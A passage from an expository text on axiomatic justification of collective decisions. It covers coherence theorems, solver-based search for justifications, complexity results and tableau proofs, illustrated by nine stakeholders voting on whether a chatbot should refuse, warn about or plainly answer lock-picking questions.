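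Adequacy prevents the developer from moving that bare assertion into the basis. "In this profile, B wins" is formally an axiom, and it meets the other three conditions. Only its absence from the corpus excludes it, so a great deal depends on who writes the corpus. Boixel and Endriss think of the corpus as the norms that the audience holds, or that we might expect it to hold, but a developer's expectations can be wrong.

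Nontriviality is needed because an explanation that no rule satisfies would imply every outcome. It would be vacuously true that every rule satisfying it elects A, and also that every such rule elects B.

Whether a basis is contradictory can depend on how many people vote. Boixel and Endriss limit reinforcement to groups drawn from the actual voters, because they think explanations for ordinary users shouldn't refer to extra people. Under this limit, all seven of their axioms are compatible when there are three voters and three options. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, satisfies them all. With nine voters, reinforcement and the Condorcet principle conflict, as the earlier proof shows.

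The restriction also makes some outcomes impossible to justify. If two people report A>B>C and one reports B>C>A, A and B tie under the Borda rule with 4 points each. Boixel and Endriss's program couldn't justify that tie, although it could have done so with imaginary extra voters.

### Justifying the warning, and then the refusal

The warning (B) has a very short justification. The normative basis is the Condorcet principle, and the explanation is a single instance of it. B is the Condorcet winner in this profile, so it wins alone. The basis is nontrivial because Black's rule satisfies the principle.

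Refusal (A) takes more work. The basis consists of tops-only, anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle, faithfulness and reinforcement. The idea is to divide the nine people into groups whose results are easy to determine:

1. Form two groups of three, each with one supporter of each option. Their rankings are A>B>C, B>C>A and C>B>A. By tops-only, the outcome stays the same if the third person reports C>A>B instead. Now rename A as B, B as C and C as A. The same three rankings reappear, but with different owners. By neutrality the winners must change names too, and by anonymity the outcome must stay the same. This is possible only if all three options tie, because a rule has to elect something.
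2. Form a pair with the rankings A>B>C and B>C>A. By tops-only, the second person may as well report B>A>C. Both people now prefer A to C, so C does not win, by the Pareto principle. If A and B trade names, the two people have merely exchanged rankings, so A and B tie.
3. One person is left, with the ranking A>B>C. By faithfulness, A wins alone.
4. Merge the four groups one at a time. A is the only option that wins in all of them, so by reinforcement A wins alone among all nine.

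The plurality rule satisfies all six axioms, so this basis is nontrivial as well. Some steps of the argument use hypothetical rankings in place of the ones people reported, but no step adds anyone to the nine.

The explanation contains 14 instances: three for each group of three, four for the pair, one for the last person and three for the mergers. Treating the two groups of three as a single group of six would reduce the total to 10. Both versions meet the definition, because explanatoriness requires only that nothing can be removed, even though a shorter argument may exist.

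The developer could also drop the Pareto principle from the basis. Suppose C won alone in the pair. C wins for a single C supporter by faithfulness, so if one joined the pair, C would be the sole winner by reinforcement. But the three people would then have three different first choices, and step 1 shows that such a group ties. C therefore cannot win alone in the pair, so by symmetry A and B must both be among the winners, which is all that step 4 needs. This leaves the five axioms in Sekiguchi's characterisation of plurality. Alternatively, the developer could keep the Pareto principle and drop faithfulness, which follows from it. Boixel and Endriss point out that some audiences may still prefer an argument from faithfulness because faithfulness assumes less.

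### One basis cannot justify two outcomes

Both answers have a justification, but Boixel and Endriss proved a coherence theorem stating that, for a given profile, the same normative basis cannot justify two different outcomes.

To prove this, suppose that a basis N justifies both W₁ and W₂ for a profile R, with explanations E₁ and E₂. By nontriviality, some rule F satisfies every axiom in N. By relevance, E₁ and E₂ contain only instances of those axioms, so F satisfies these instances. By explanatoriness, F(R) = W₁ and F(R) = W₂. A rule gives one outcome for each profile, so W₁ = W₂.

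The two outcomes must also be the same if one basis contains the other, since a rule that satisfies the larger basis also satisfies the smaller one. The same proof works for any two bases that a single rule can satisfy. So if two bases justify different outcomes for the same profile, no rule can satisfy both.

This explains a result from Boixel and Endriss's experiments with three voters and three options. For each of the 216 possible profiles, they found exactly one outcome that their seven axioms could justify. Black's rule satisfies all seven axioms in that setting, so the axioms could not have justified two different outcomes for the same profile.

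No rule can satisfy both bases, because in the chatbot case it would have to elect only B and also only A. The Condorcet principle conflicts with tops-only. If the three supporters of the warning had reported B>A>C and the two supporters of plain answering had reported C>A>B, A would have beaten B by 6 to 3 and C by 7 to 2. The Condorcet principle would then require the winner to change from B to A, but tops-only would require it to stay the same because nobody's first choice had changed. The Condorcet principle also conflicts with reinforcement, so anyone who accepts it has to reject at least two of the axioms behind refusal.

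That may seem a high price for a one-line argument. Boixel and Endriss themselves suggest that the Condorcet principle is less a basic norm than a description of a family of voting rules, and that some people will find a justification from it unsatisfactory. But the warning has another justification, which uses the same basis as refusal except that cancellation takes the place of tops-only:

1. Take two people who report A>B>C and the two who report C>B>A. Every one-to-one comparison is a 2–2 tie, so all three options tie by cancellation.
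2. Form two pairs, each with the rankings A>B>C and B>C>A. Both members of a pair prefer B to C, so C does not win, by the Pareto principle. Could A win alone? If it did, then A would also win alone in a pair with the names of B and C exchanged, A>C>B and C>B>A, by neutrality and anonymity. By reinforcement, A would win alone when these two pairs merged. But every comparison among those four people is a 2–2 tie, so all options must tie. Therefore B is among the winners in each pair.
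3. One person is left, with the ranking B>C>A, so B wins alone by faithfulness.
4. B is the only option that wins in every group, so it wins alone among all nine.

The Borda rule satisfies these six axioms. The arguments for refusal and for the warning now share anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle, faithfulness and reinforcement, and differ only over tops-only and cancellation. No rule can satisfy both of those and the Pareto principle. Suppose two people report A>B>C and C>B>A. Cancellation makes all three options tie. Tops-only requires the same tie if the two people instead report A>C>B and C>A>B, but the Pareto principle then excludes B because both people rank it last.

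So the nine people's dispute again comes down to whether second and third choices should count.

### Three uses

Boixel and Endriss describe three situations in which people might want such justifications. In the first, a professional society has elected a president using a rule that its statutes prescribe but that many delegates neither chose nor fully understand. The election committee publishes the anonymised ballots, so that anyone can check the count, and a justification of the result. The justification may use axioms that characterise the prescribed rule, or more convincing ones that happen to support the same winner. A developer who has already trained the chatbot is in the same position as the committee.

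In the second, colleagues are discussing a business strategy and hope to agree unanimously. They take a straw poll from time to time and check which proposals they could justify from the current preferences, and with which axioms. Early on, they can usually justify several proposals. They then weigh the axioms as well as the proposals, and their preferences may change as they talk. The nine people could do the same before training starts.

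The third case is a new research centre whose members have learned that no voting rule has every property they want. Instead of fixing a rule, they rank the axioms by appeal and, for each decision, adopt the outcome with the best justification. To compare two bases, they look at the least appealing axiom in each, then at the second least appealing if those are the same, and so on. If the nine people ranked tops-only last, both bases for the warning would beat the one for refusal.

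Boixel (2020), in *Computer-aided Reasoning about Collective Decision Making*, matches each use of a justification to a feature of the definition. A committee defending a result benefits because one outcome can have several justifications. Deliberation requires that different axioms can support different outcomes. Deciding without a rule depends on the coherence theorem, which prevents the best basis from recommending two outcomes at once. It also requires the ranking of bases to include one strong enough to settle every profile.

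The third use still produces a voting rule, although nobody chose it directly. An exercise in *Axiomatic Justification of Election Outcomes* (Endriss, 2020) shows this. Suppose a group relies on the Condorcet principle wherever it determines the outcome, and otherwise on neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. The last four axioms characterise the Borda rule if reinforcement may refer to extra voters, so the group is in effect using Black's rule.

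*Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein, 2022) develops this use into a full decision procedure. With this procedure, a group does not have to discard an axiom altogether because of an impossibility theorem. It can keep both reinforcement and the Condorcet principle on its list and apply each where it ranks highest. However, the group's decisions as a whole are no longer guaranteed to satisfy either one. Black's rule, for example, violates reinforcement in larger electorates.

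### When someone rejects an axiom

Suppose the developer justifies the warning with the Condorcet principle, and one of the four people who wanted a refusal rejects that principle. Relative to that person's corpus, the argument fails adequacy and so isn't a justification. Even when an argument is valid, a person who is sure that the outcome is wrong can conclude that one of the axioms is wrong.

A person may have a good reason to reject an axiom. Cailloux and Endriss present a profile, based on an argument by Peter Fishburn, in which 101 voters rank nine options. One option beats every other by 51 to 50, so it is the Condorcet winner, yet nobody puts it first and 50 voters put it sixth or last. Another option is the first choice of 50 voters, and nobody puts it below fifth. Many people would elect the second option, and they can cite this case to reject the Condorcet principle everywhere,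 including in the chatbot case.

Cailloux and Endriss also discuss how to defend the Borda rule when it passes over a Condorcet winner. Their algorithm could produce a complete proof of the Borda outcome, but they expect this would hardly convince a critic. They suggest replying with Fishburn's example, which addresses the principle behind the criticism. So when someone disputes an axiom, the developer needs an argument about that axiom rather than another derivation of the outcome.

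Another derivation can help if it avoids the disputed axiom. For example, someone who rejects the Condorcet principle may still accept the argument from cancellation. There may also be other arguments for refusal. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) replaces tops-only and faithfulness with a condition about clones, or near-copies of an option. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) lists two older characterisations of plurality that also do without tops-only. These results don't automatically yield justifications in Boixel and Endriss's sense, which have to stay within the actual people and options, but they suggest that rejecting tops-only may not be enough to defeat the case for refusal. Rejecting reinforcement would weaken that case more, because all of these characterisations include it.

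The developer might therefore offer different people different arguments. Boixel and Endriss suggest that their election committee could publish several justifications to have a better chance of convincing everyone. Political philosophers disagree about whether this is good enough for laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains, consensus theorists require reasons that people share or can all access, while convergence theorists let each person accept the same policy for different reasons. For a chatbot's answer to lock-picking questions, convergence seems sufficient to me-

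-the nine people have to live with the same answer, but they don't need the same reasons for it.

Even so, the developer cannot justify the warning to every stakeholder from principles they already hold. One example is a stakeholder who holds exactly the six axioms behind refusal. Plurality satisfies all six, and together they force A, so by the coherence theorem no selection from them can justify B. The developer can still try to change this person's mind about tops-only.

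Accepting an outcome is also different from accepting the rule that produced it. *Axiomatic Choice* models a person's position as an axiom that a decision either obeys or violates, and separates demands on the outcome from demands on the rule. If the developer used the Borda rule, choosing the warning meets the demand that the Condorcet winner should win this time, but not the demand for a rule that always elects Condorcet winners, because the Borda rule sometimes fails to elect them. A stakeholder with the second demand can accept every step of the Condorcet argument and still object to the developer's method.

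Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes a way to decide when such disagreements persist. Each person names the procedure they consider right, and the group picks the option that the most people's procedures would select. If the four people who want a refusal named plurality and the other five named the Borda rule, the warning would win by 5 to 4. This takes everyone's view of the procedure into account, but the four could object that counting procedures this way relies on a principle that is itself contestable. At some point the group has to rely on a principle that not everyone has accepted, or leave the question open.

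## How a program finds and checks a justification, and how hard that is

Someone had to work out how to divide the nine people into groups before arguing for refusal or for the warning. A developer with many outcomes to justify would rather have a program do this, and so would a stakeholder who wonders whether another outcome could be justified. Boixel and Endriss wrote such a program, which translates the search for a justification into a kind of problem that existing software solves well.

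### From axioms to constraints

The puzzle is a constraint satisfaction problem. It has variables, a list of possible values for each variable, and constraints that rule out some combinations of values. A program called a solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints, much as a person does with a sudoku.

In this case there is one variable for each possible profile, and its value is the outcome in that profile. Suppose only Ann and Ben are choosing among the three answers. Six profiles contain only Ann's ranking, six contain only Ben's and 36 contain both, which makes 48 variables. Each variable can take seven values, because any non-empty set of the three answers can win. Choosing a value for every variable gives a complete voting rule, so there are 7⁴⁸ possible rules, or roughly 4 × 10⁴⁰.

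Every axiom instance becomes a constraint. For example, these two come from faithfulness and reinforcement:

- If only Ben votes and he reports C>B>A, the outcome is {C}.
- Take the outcome when only Ann votes and reports A>B>C, and the outcome when only Ben votes and reports A>C>B. If the two have any options in common, exactly those options win when Ann and Ben both vote this way.

The program then adds a goal constraint, which requires the disputed profile to have an outcome other than the target outcome (the one to be justified). This sets up a proof by contradiction. If no voting rule can satisfy both the axioms and this constraint, then the axioms imply the target outcome.

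The trouble is the number of profiles. For n people and m options, it is

Σ (from k = 1 to n) C(n, k) · (m!)ᵏ = (m! + 1)ⁿ − 1

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k people who vote, and m! is the number of possible rankings. The shorter formula on the right holds because each person either abstains or reports one of m! rankings, and the case where everyone abstains doesn't count. With three options, there are 7² − 1 = 48 profiles for two people, 342 for three, and 40,353,606 for nine. With four options, there are about 3.8 trillion for nine people.

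The number of constraints grows even faster. Nine people can split into two groups in 255 ways, and each split of a profile gives one instance of the reinforcement axiom. The profiles in which all nine vote therefore give about 2.6 billion instances of that axiom alone.

### Finding the conflict

Suppose Ann reports A>B>C, Ben reports B>A>C, and the program has to justify a tie between A and B. Four constraints are enough for a contradiction:

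1. **Pareto principle:** both people prefer A to C, so C does not win.
2. **Anonymity:** the outcome stays the same if Ann and Ben swap rankings.
3. **Neutrality:** if A and B trade names in both rankings, they also trade places in the outcome.
4. **Goal:** the outcome is not {A, B}.

The first constraint leaves {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Swapping the names of A and B has the same effect on this profile as swapping the two people's rankings. Anonymity and neutrality therefore require the outcome to stay the same when A and B are swapped, which excludes {A} and {B}. The goal constraint excludes {A, B}, so no outcome is left.

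All four constraints are necessary. Without anonymity, for instance, Ann's first choice could always win. Computer scientists call such a collection a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of constraints that has no solution but would have one if any single constraint were dropped. The three constraints other than the goal constraint form an explanation, in the sense used in the definition of a justification.

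Boixel and Endriss proved that this correspondence always holds, which gives them a complete search procedure:

1. Write down all the constraints, and record which axiom each one came from.
2. Ask the solver whether any voting rule satisfies them all. If one does, the corpus cannot force the target outcome, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, find a minimal unsatisfiable subset that contains the goal constraint. The other constraints in it are the explanation, and the axioms they came from are the normative basis.
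4. Ask the solver whether any voting rule satisfies every instance of those axioms. If so, return the justification. If not, go back to step 3 and look for another subset.

Step 4, the nontriviality check, has to test the axioms in full because the few instances in an explanation may be compatible even when the axioms themselves are not. For example, if the nine people's corpus contains both reinforcement and the Condorcet principle, the constraints conflict whatever outcome the developer wants to defend. Some of these conflicts don't involve the target outcome, and the program avoids them by considering only subsets of constraints that include the goal constraint. The nontriviality check then rejects any explanation that relies on both axioms.

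There may be several minimal subsets. For example, Ann and Ben also both prefer B to C, so the program can exclude C with that instance of the Pareto principle instead. As *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes* points out, a minimal subset identifies the parts of the axioms that force the outcome but doesn't show how they do so. Someone still has to arrange those parts into an argument.

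### All the profiles of three people and three options

In their experiments with three people and three options, Boixel and Endriss needed to run the program on only ten of the 216 profiles. Each of the others differs from one of these ten only in the names of the people or the options.

For one profile and one target outcome, finding all the minimal justifications took between 5 and 30 minutes on a desktop processor. A justification is minimal if it needs every axiom in its basis. Cases with no justification took longest, because the program had to exhaust every possibility. Some results also had to be sorted by hand, because the definition of an instance in the software did not quite match the one in the theory.

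In 204 of the 216 profiles there is a Condorcet winner, and a single instance of the Condorcet principle justifies electing it. The more interesting question is how often the other six axioms in the corpus can do the same job:

| Type of profile | Number | Axioms that justify the outcome without the Condorcet principle |
|---|---|---|
| All three people have the same first choice | 24 | Pareto principle, or faithfulness and reinforcement |
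| Two people report exactly opposite rankings | 90 | Cancellation and reinforcement, with either faithfulness or the Pareto principle |
| Two people tie and the third settles it | 54 | Anonymity, neutrality, Pareto principle and reinforcement |
| Two people report A>B>C and the third reports B>C>A or C>A>B (or the same with other names) | 36 | None |
| The majorities form a cycle | 12 | Anonymity and neutrality (all three options tie) |

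An example of the third type is A>B>C, B>A>C and A>C>B. The first two rankings are Ann's and Ben's, so A and B tie. The third person alone would elect A, so by reinforcement A wins when all three vote.

The six axioms can justify the Condorcet winner in 168 of the 204 profiles. In the 12 cyclic profiles, the program could justify only the three-way tie, which is reassuring because nothing in such a profile distinguishes one option from another.

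The 36 failures fall into two classes of 18. In one class, the third person reports B>C>A and the Borda rule ties A and B, as in the earlier example. The program fails to justify the tie even though the corpus contains all four axioms that characterise the Borda rule.

It can't, because Black's rule elects only the Condorcet winner, A, and also satisfies the whole corpus as long as reinforcement covers only the three actual voters.

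Two more voters change this. Nardi (2021), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, gives a derivation that works as follows when applied to this profile:

1. Add two people who report B>A>C and C>A>B. Their rankings are exact opposites, so on their own all three options would tie, by cancellation. By reinforcement, the five people together must elect whatever the original three elect.
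2. Now divide the same five people differently. Three of them report A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, which is a cycle, so all three options tie.
3. The other two report A>B>C and B>A>C, so A and B tie, as they did for Ann and Ben.
4. By reinforcement, A and B are the winners among all five. By step 1, they are also the winners among the original three.

This five-person profile showed earlier why rules that award points by position must sometimes fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Black's rule elects A alone there too, so it violates the unrestricted form of reinforcement and no longer rules out a justification. Excluding imaginary voters from the argument is reasonable, but it means a finding that no justification exists can depend on which voters the argument may mention.

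### Searching outwards from the disputed profile

A program that takes up to half an hour to find a justification for three people is of little use for a group of nine. Nardi developed a much faster method in a thesis, and Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) published it in a paper with the same title.

Part of the gain comes from counting how many people hold each ranking and ignoring who they are:

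| People | Options | Profiles with named people | Profiles that only count rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 48 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 342 | 83 |
| 9 | 3 | 40,353,606 | 5,004 |
| 8 | 4 | 152,587,890,624 | 10,518,299 |

The drawback is that every justification now relies on anonymity, even if the normative basis doesn't include it. Few people would object to that in a vote among equals, but it would matter if some stakeholders had a claim to more weight, as the recipients of a food donation might.

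The rest of the gain comes from the order of the search. Two profiles are linked if they appear together in an axiom instance. Nardi proved that the profiles in any explanation form a connected network that includes the disputed one. A group of instances with no link to the disputed profile cannot affect its outcome, so a minimal explanation would not contain it.

The program can therefore start at the disputed profile and work outwards. It first tries only the instances that mention no other profile. If these don't force the outcome, it adds the profiles one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, calling the solver each time. It can stop at the first justification it finds, without writing down most of the constraints.

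The chatbot case shows how short the route can be. Nardi's corpus leaves out the Condorcet principle and adds positive responsiveness, the requirement that if a winner moves up in somebody's ranking and nothing else changes, it becomes the sole winner. With it, a new argument for the warning (B) is available:

1. Imagine eight people, four who report A>B>C and four who report C>B>A. All three options tie, by cancellation.
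2. Two of the last four move B to the top and now report B>C>A. B was already among the winners, so it now wins alone, by positive responsiveness.
3. One more person reports B>C>A. Alone, this person would elect B, by faithfulness.
4. Together these are the nine people's actual rankings, so B wins alone by reinforcement.

The eight-person group in step 2 and the single person in step 3 are one step from the full profile, because one instance of reinforcement mentions all three profiles. The tie in step 1 is two steps away. There are only 29 ways to split the nine-person profile into two groups when names don't matter, so the program has few splits to check first.

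The program also skips instances that follow from others. If two people raise B, for example, it can treat this as one person raising B and then another, so it needs no separate constraint for the double change. Skipping these instances makes the network smaller but the routes longer, so Nardi also gave the program some ready-made consequences of the axioms. One is a rule for recognising options that must all win or all lose because the profile treats them symmetrically.

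With no limit on distance, the search finds at least one justification for every set of axioms that can justify the outcome, using all or part of that set. Nardi considers this enough because people are more likely to disagree about the axioms than about which of two explanations from the same axioms to use. The method works poorly with some axioms, such as non-imposition, which requires each option to win alone in at least one profile. A single instance of this axiom mentions every profile, so every profile is one step away and the program has to generate the whole network at once.

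### How well the faster search works

Nardi tested the program on every profile type with three options and two to eight people, and with four options and two to four people. For larger groups, Nardi used samples of 180 profiles in the thesis. For some samples, Nardi drew six small groups of voters from each of 30 elections in PrefLib, a public library of real preference data. Others were uniformly random, and a third kind came from an urn model, in which each ranking drawn becomes more likely to be drawn again, so that blocs of identical voters form. The published paper reports on the exhaustive, uniformly random and PrefLib profiles, and the *Supplementary Material* (2022) contains the code and a full record of its results.

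These are some of the results from the thesis:

| Options | People | Profiles | Justified | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Every type | 222 of 222 | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 12 | Real elections | 180 of 180 | 1.2 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | Every type | 68 of 111 | 1.1 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | Real elections | 161 of 180 | 57 seconds | 8 minutes |
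| 4 | 8 | Uniformly random | 167 of 180 | 156 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | Urn model | 136 of 180 | 110 seconds | 9 minutes |

With three options, the program failed to justify only two types of profile. One was the three-person Borda tie. The other has four people, three who report A>B>C and one who reports B>C>A, and its usual derivation relies on that same tie. Once the group has five members, the five-person argument can be used without inventing anyone, and both become justifiable. The program justified every profile tested with three options and five or more people. The chatbot's group of nine falls between two of the sizes Nardi tested, eight and ten.

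For three people and three options, the new method took at most 0.14 seconds per profile, while the old program took 5 to 30 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it stopped at the first justification while the old program looked for all the minimal ones. Nardi also ran the tests on a supercomputer, though the times for such small cases hardly change on an ordinary machine. Even so, the old program could not realistically have handled ten or twelve people.

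Finding a justification is much harder with four options. Overall, the program found one for 3,264 of 4,490 profiles, or 73%. It searched only up to three steps from the disputed profile, because going further took far more time and memory. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the outcome has no justification, even from the same axioms.

The success rates reflect only justifications of the Borda outcome. The Borda rule satisfies all the axioms in the corpus, so by the coherence theorem they cannot justify any other outcome. A stakeholder who asked the program to justify refusal would get nothing, however long it ran, because the corpus doesn't include the tops-only axiom.

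The program also did better when the voting rules agreed on a winner, which is probably when people least need a justification. In the four-option profiles from real elections, it succeeded 90% of the time when the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner and won alone, but only 56% of the time when the two rules disagreed or there was no Condorcet winner. Profiles generated with the urn model had the lowest success rate overall. This suggests that blocs of like-minded voters make the task harder, although Nardi warns that the samples are too small to be sure.

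Nardi had in mind groups that can discuss a justification in person, such as a hiring committee or a company's strategy team. A panel of nine people who set a chatbot's policy on one kind of request would be such a group, unlike the 1,002 participants who voted on a public constitution. Nobody has tried the program on preference data from an AI system.

### Worst-case difficulty

Boixel and de Haan studied how hard it is to check whether a given justification is correct and to decide whether one exists. They distinguished between supplying the axioms as a list of every instance and stating each axiom in general form, such as "for every profile and every pair of options". A general statement takes one line but can stand for exponentially many instances.

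| | Checking a justification | Deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Instances listed | DP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Axioms in general form | NEXP-hard | NEXP-hard |

The labels are names for classes of yes-or-no questions. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

- **NP** contains the questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. In **coNP**, every "no" has one.
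- **DP** contains questions that combine one from NP with one from coNP, and the answer is "yes" only if it is "yes" to both.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever the reply?", where both choice and reply are short.
- **NEXP** is like NP, except that the proof, and the time to check it, may be exponentially long.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

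Checking a justification combines two kinds of question. A voting rule that satisfies all the other instances but elects a different outcome shows that an instance isn't superfluous. This proof is short, as in NP, because only the profiles mentioned in the listed instances matter. Showing that the instances force the outcome requires excluding every rule that satisfies them and produces a different one. In general, no short proof of this is known, though there is a short refutation if it is false, as in coNP.

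To prove that the task is this hard, Boixel and de Haan showed that a fast method for checking justifications would also solve a known difficult problem. That problem is to decide whether a list of logical clauses about true-or-false variables is contradictory but would stop being so if any one clause were removed. For example, the list "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q" meets both conditions.

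The translation uses three options, T, F and N, and one profile for each variable. A variable is true if T wins in its profile and false if F wins. Each clause becomes an axiom that holds if the clause is true or if N wins in any of the clause's profiles. One further axiom requires N to win in all the profiles or in none. In the example, no combination of true and false satisfies all four clauses, so N has to win in every profile. If we remove any one clause, some combination works and N need not win. The five axioms are a correct justification for N precisely because the list of clauses is minimally contradictory.

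To decide whether a justification exists, the program must also choose the normative basis, which adds another layer of complexity. In the corresponding proof, choosing axioms means fixing the values of some variables, and that choice has to work for every combination of values of the others.

For axioms in general form, the proof uses map colouring, the problem of deciding whether each point in a network can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two connected points match. In the version used here, the network has 2ⁿ points, but a short formula describes which of them are connected. The proof represents each point as a profile in which n people rank three options, red, green and blue, and all put red first. Each person can still rank green and blue in either order, so there are exactly 2ⁿ such profiles, one for each point. The winner in a profile is that point's colour.

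The corpus contains a single, artificial axiom. It requires one winner in every profile, different winners in profiles whose points are connected, and a win for red in the disputed profile, which does not correspond to any point in the network. The axiom therefore forces red to win, but whether it justifies red depends on whether any voting rule satisfies it. Such a rule exists only if the network has a valid colouring.

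So the nontriviality check is the only hard part of this proof. For well-known axioms, such as those that characterise the Borda rule, theorists have often done this check already, which removes the need to search through exponentially many profiles.

### What makes the problem easier

A program can do both tasks quickly if the instances are listed and each mentions only one profile, because instances about other profiles then can't affect the disputed one. Instances of the Pareto principle, the Condorcet principle, cancellation and faithfulness each mention only one profile, but only the Condorcet principle rules anything out in the nine-person profile.

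The existence question becomes NP-hard again if each axiom can involve two profiles. The colouring proof still applies, because its ban on matching colours at two connected points involves only two profiles. Anonymity and neutrality also connect two profiles, and reinforcement connects three. Boixel and de Haan suggest that, with mild further restrictions, the two-profile case might fall within NP, where modern solvers are often effective.

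Those solvers are the main reason not to conclude from the hardness results that justifications are impractical to find. Nardi notes that deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is NP-complete, yet programs routinely do this for formulas with millions of clauses. Worst-case results describe the hardest inputs, and the inputs in these proofs look nothing like the axioms people argue about. The proofs don't establish how hard the search is for one fixed list of familiar axioms.

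The hardness results do rule out a method that is fast for every corpus in general form. This doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because mathematicians have proved that NEXP-hard problems have no fast solution. When the instances are listed, a fast method would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Boixel and Endriss's original approach writes out exponentially many constraints and passes them to a solver, and Boixel and de Haan conclude that nobody can fundamentally improve on that in the general case. Better programs will have to exploit particular axioms, as Nardi's does, so a developer who adds an unusual axiom to the corpus can't count on the same speed.

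### Checking somebody else's justification

Boixel and de Haan show that a published justification can be hard to check, unlike a completed sudoku, which anyone can verify in a minute. If the developer publishes only a set of axioms and a set of instances, even an expert with a powerful computer may be unable to confirm that they meet the definition of a justification, and a lay reader has even less chance.

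The developer can make the job easier by publishing more than the definition requires. For the four-instance argument for the warning, that would mean:

- **The steps in order,** so that a reader can confirm that the instances force the outcome without considering other voting rules. (How long such a list becomes is a separate problem.)
- **A rule that satisfies all the axioms,** with a proof or a reference. Here the Borda rule would do.
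- **A reason why each instance is necessary.** Without faithfulness, for example, the ninth person alone might elect C. The two groups would then have no winner in common, and reinforcement would put no limit on the result.

If time is short, the check for superfluous instances can wait, because the conclusion still follows when an argument includes one. A gap in the steps is more serious, because the axioms may not lead to the warning. Contradictory axioms are the hardest fault to notice, because every step can still be valid.

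## How long a readable explanation gets, and what shorter kinds exist

Nardi's search finds axiom instances that force an outcome but doesn't arrange them into an argument. Computer scientists have automated that step too and calculated how long the arguments get. With hundreds of options, they are too long for almost anyone to read. Some researchers therefore cite the ballots and the voting rule instead of axioms.

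### From a set of instances to a proof

In *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes*, Boixel, Endriss and de Haan adapt the tableau method, a standard technique in logic. The method starts from the opposite of the desired conclusion and follows the consequences until every possibility ends in a contradiction.

Their example has three organisers of a galactic singing contest, who must choose between Earth (E) and the planet Kepler-452b (K). Abb and Bah prefer Earth, and Cus prefers Kepler. A simple majority favours Earth, but the organisers have to justify the choice from four principles in their constitution: faithfulness, anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. The proof goes like this:

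1. Assume that Earth does not win alone. Then the outcome for all three voters is either Kepler or a tie.
2. If only Abb voted, Earth would win alone, by faithfulness.
3. Now suppose only Bah and Cus vote. Either Earth wins alone or it doesn't, so the proof splits into two branches.
4. **If Earth wins alone with Bah and Cus,** it wins alone in both groups. By reinforcement it then wins alone among all three, which contradicts step 1. This branch closes.
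5. **If it doesn't,** Bah and Cus elect Kepler or produce a tie. Swap the planets' names in their rankings. By neutrality, the outcome is now Earth or a tie. But Bah and Cus have merely exchanged rankings, so by anonymity the outcome can't have changed. Only a tie fits both conditions.
6. Abb elects Earth, and Bah and Cus tie. By reinforcement Earth wins alone among all three, which contradicts step 1 again. This branch closes too, and the proof is complete.

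Each point in the formal version is a list of statements such as "with these voters, the outcome is K or a tie". The calculus allows three operations on the list. An axiom instance can rule out outcomes for a profile. A branching step divides the remaining outcomes for a profile into two cases. A simplification step merges two statements about the same profile and keeps only the outcomes in both. A branch closes when some profile has no outcomes left.

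Boixel, Endriss and de Haan proved that this procedure always stops, and that all the branches close exactly when the axiom instances force the outcome. The order of the steps doesn't affect whether the proof succeeds. A failed attempt is also informative, because an open branch partly describes a voting rule that satisfies the instances and elects something else. If someone who wanted the chatbot to refuse asked why the developer can't derive a refusal from the axioms behind the Borda rule, an open branch would provide a counterexample.

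The order affects how easy the proof is to read. To find a good proof, the researchers first compute a small set of axiom instances and then use answer set programming. In this method, a programmer describes what counts as a valid solution and which solutions are better, and a solver searches for the best one. Finding trees like the one for Earth took a few minutes. That tree has the fewest possible points, and among trees of that size it brings in new profiles as late as possible. The definition doesn't require the smallest tree, since the smallest may not be the clearest. The researchers' first impression was that short proofs with little branching are easiest to follow, but they leave the question to experiments with readers.

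Boixel, Endriss and Nardi also built an online demonstration, *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions* (2022), which runs Nardi's search and displays the justifications it finds. People can comfortably read only small examples. A tableau can grow exponentially with the number of voters and options, which is consistent with the hardness results for finding justifications.

### Explaining a Borda winner

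An explanation can be much shorter than the worst case if we fix a rule and its axioms in advance. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) proved in *Explainable Voting* that with m options, the outcome of the Borda rule always has an explanation of O(m²) steps, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than m².

Their method depends on margins. The margin of one option over another is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. Among the nine people with the chatbot, the warning (B) leads refusal (A) by 1 and plain answering (C) by 5, and C leads A by 1. An option's Borda score is half the sum of its margins plus n(m−1)/2, where n is the number of people. For the warning this gives (1 + 5)/2 + 9 = 12. Two groups with the same margins therefore have the same winners, and if the groups are also the same size, they have the same Borda scores. The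 method can therefore replace the real profile with one that is easier to argue about.

Peters and colleagues build the replacement from the same two kinds of small profile as Cailloux and Endriss:

- **An elementary profile** has two voters who agree on the top group of options but on nothing else. The options in that group should tie for the win.
- **A cyclic profile** has one voter for each option, and their rankings rotate, as in A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. All the options should tie.

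For the nine people, the argument would run as follows:

1. Imagine four pairs who report B>A>C and B>C>A. In each pair, B wins alone.
2. Add one pair who report A>B>C and B>A>C. Here A and B tie.
3. Add five groups of three with the rotating rankings above. In each of these, all three options tie.
4. B is the only option that wins in every group, so by reinforcement it wins alone among these 25 people.
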